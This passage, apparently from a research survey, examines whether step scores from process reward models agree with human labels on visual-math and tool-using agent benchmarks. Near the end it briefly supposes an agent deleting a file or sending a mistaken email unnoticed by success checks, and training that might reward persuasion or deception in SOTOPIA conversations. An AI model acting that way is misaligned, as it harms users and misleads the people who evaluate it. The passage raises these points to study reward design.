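The most direct evidence comes from questions that include an image. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on hard labels from 16 rollouts per step. It also introduced VisualProcessBench, for which people marked all 26,950 steps of 2,866 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A verifier's score is the average of its F1 for recognizing correct steps and its F1 for recognizing wrong ones, ignoring neutral steps. Random guessing scores about 50. These scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

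The PRM scored 62.0, compared with 48.0 for a prompted model of the same size and 60.3 for GPT-4o. A verifier that correctly judged 64% of the correct steps and 64% of the wrong ones would also score about 62, so the PRM does agree with people, but only modestly.

Later work has found much the same. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, four base models scored between 48 and 52 before training on soft labels and between 61 and 62 afterward. *VRPRM* (2025) reached 69.2 with a verifier that reasons before it scores, but its training included 5,500 supervised step labels.

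*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of several PRMs and gives the lower ones extra weight. It does this because the completer that labels the training data is often stronger than the model that later uses the scores. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per prefix from a 2-billion-parameter model and found that an ordinary PRM's scores were too high on average, especially on an unfamiliar set of problems. Some of the PRM's errors are therefore also errors about value, at least for that weaker model.

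Wang and colleagues also trained a PRM on progress labels, which record whether each step raised or lowered the success rate. It scored only 55.0. They attribute the low score to noisy labels, and a calculation supports this. If a step leaves the true success rate unchanged at 0.5, two estimates from 16 rollouts each will be equal only 14% of the time, so the label will wrongly show a decline in 43% of cases and an improvement in another 43%. The low score is therefore weak evidence against using progress as a label.

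The human labels also have limits. Thirteen people marked the steps in three days, or about 690 steps per person per day. In an eight-hour day, that is about 40 seconds per step, compared with 15 minutes for the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions and sent back batches in which they found errors.

VisualProcessBench is also mostly mathematics with pictures. Only 267 of its solutions come from MMMU, a set of university-level questions in many disciplines. Wang and colleagues' PRM scored 58.5 on these and between 61.0 and 62.7 on the four mathematics sets. The four PRMs trained on soft labels scored between 58.7 and 63.1 on MMMU, with no consistent drop from their mathematics scores. This small sample is the closest thing to a test of whether outcome-derived step scores agree with human labels outside mathematics.

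None of these results replicates Uesato and colleagues' experiment, in which the verifier was trained only on outcome labels, with no rollouts from the middle of a solution. Wang and colleagues did train an ORM, but it treated each solution as a single step, so there were no step scores to compare.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, where their PRMs judged 84% to 87% of steps correctly. This is close to the 85% from 2022, but the labels came from rollouts and GPT-4o instead of people. GPT-4o's labels also depended directly on the outcome, because a step it rated "neutral" counted as correct if the final answer was right and incorrect otherwise. The result shows that a PRM can learn such labels, but not whether people would agree with them.

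### Tool-using agents

An agent's steps are actions, such as searching the web, calling a program or replying to a customer. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. Two experts independently labeled the steps in each run as correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of the steps. The "neutral" label covered reasonable exploration that made little progress.

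Their data make it possible to estimate how well the condition for agreement holds. The first two columns below are their figures, and the last two are rough estimates from the number and average length of the runs:

| Task set | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Share of all wrong steps that belong to successful runs | Share of all correct steps that belong to successful runs |
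|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (finding facts) | 14.0% | 64.6% | 17% | 75% |
| GAIA (web research) | 12.4% | 62.6% | 5% | 43% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 3.8% | 31.9% | 9% | 54% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 48.0% | 12% | 60% |

The last two columns correspond to the hypothetical rates of good outcomes after flawed and sound steps. On all four task sets, the values are much closer to the first case, where errors usually lead to bad outcomes, than to the second.

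However, the labeling rules produce some of this gap. A step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake, and failed runs are more likely to contain mistakes that the agent never corrects. The definition of a wrong step also includes errors that drive the run away from success. Difficult tasks probably cause more wrong steps and more failures, which would widen the gap further.

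Even if outcomes are informative on these tasks, a verifier has to learn from them which steps were wrong. In failed BFCL runs, 64.3% of the steps were correct, so labeling every step in those runs as wrong would mislabel most of them. The researchers tested 20 prompted language models, not verifiers trained on outcomes. The best model matched 81.6% of the human labels and handled the first error correctly in 65.8% of runs. Models that were better at predicting whether a run had succeeded were also better at judging its steps (a correlation of 0.81), but general ability could explain both.

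*ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests PRMs on pairs of actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Several language models checked its labels, so agreement with the labels isn't the same as agreement with people.

Success checks can also miss harm. An agent might delete an important file or send a mistaken email and still complete its task. If the check doesn't cover such side effects, neither the outcome label nor additional rollouts will show that the action was a mistake.

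*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* comes closest to using outcome-derived step scores in the kind of setting that worried Uesato and colleagues. Its implicit PRM gives each action one score. Adding these scores to a standard training method raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 86.3% to 91.7% in a visual puzzle game.

In the third environment, SOTOPIA, the agent pursues a private goal in conversation with another model, and GPT-4o rates how fully it achieved the goal. Step scores raised these ratings by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. A misleading remark might help the agent reach its goal, so a higher rating can't show whether training rewarded persuasion or deception. People would have to label the individual remarks to find out.
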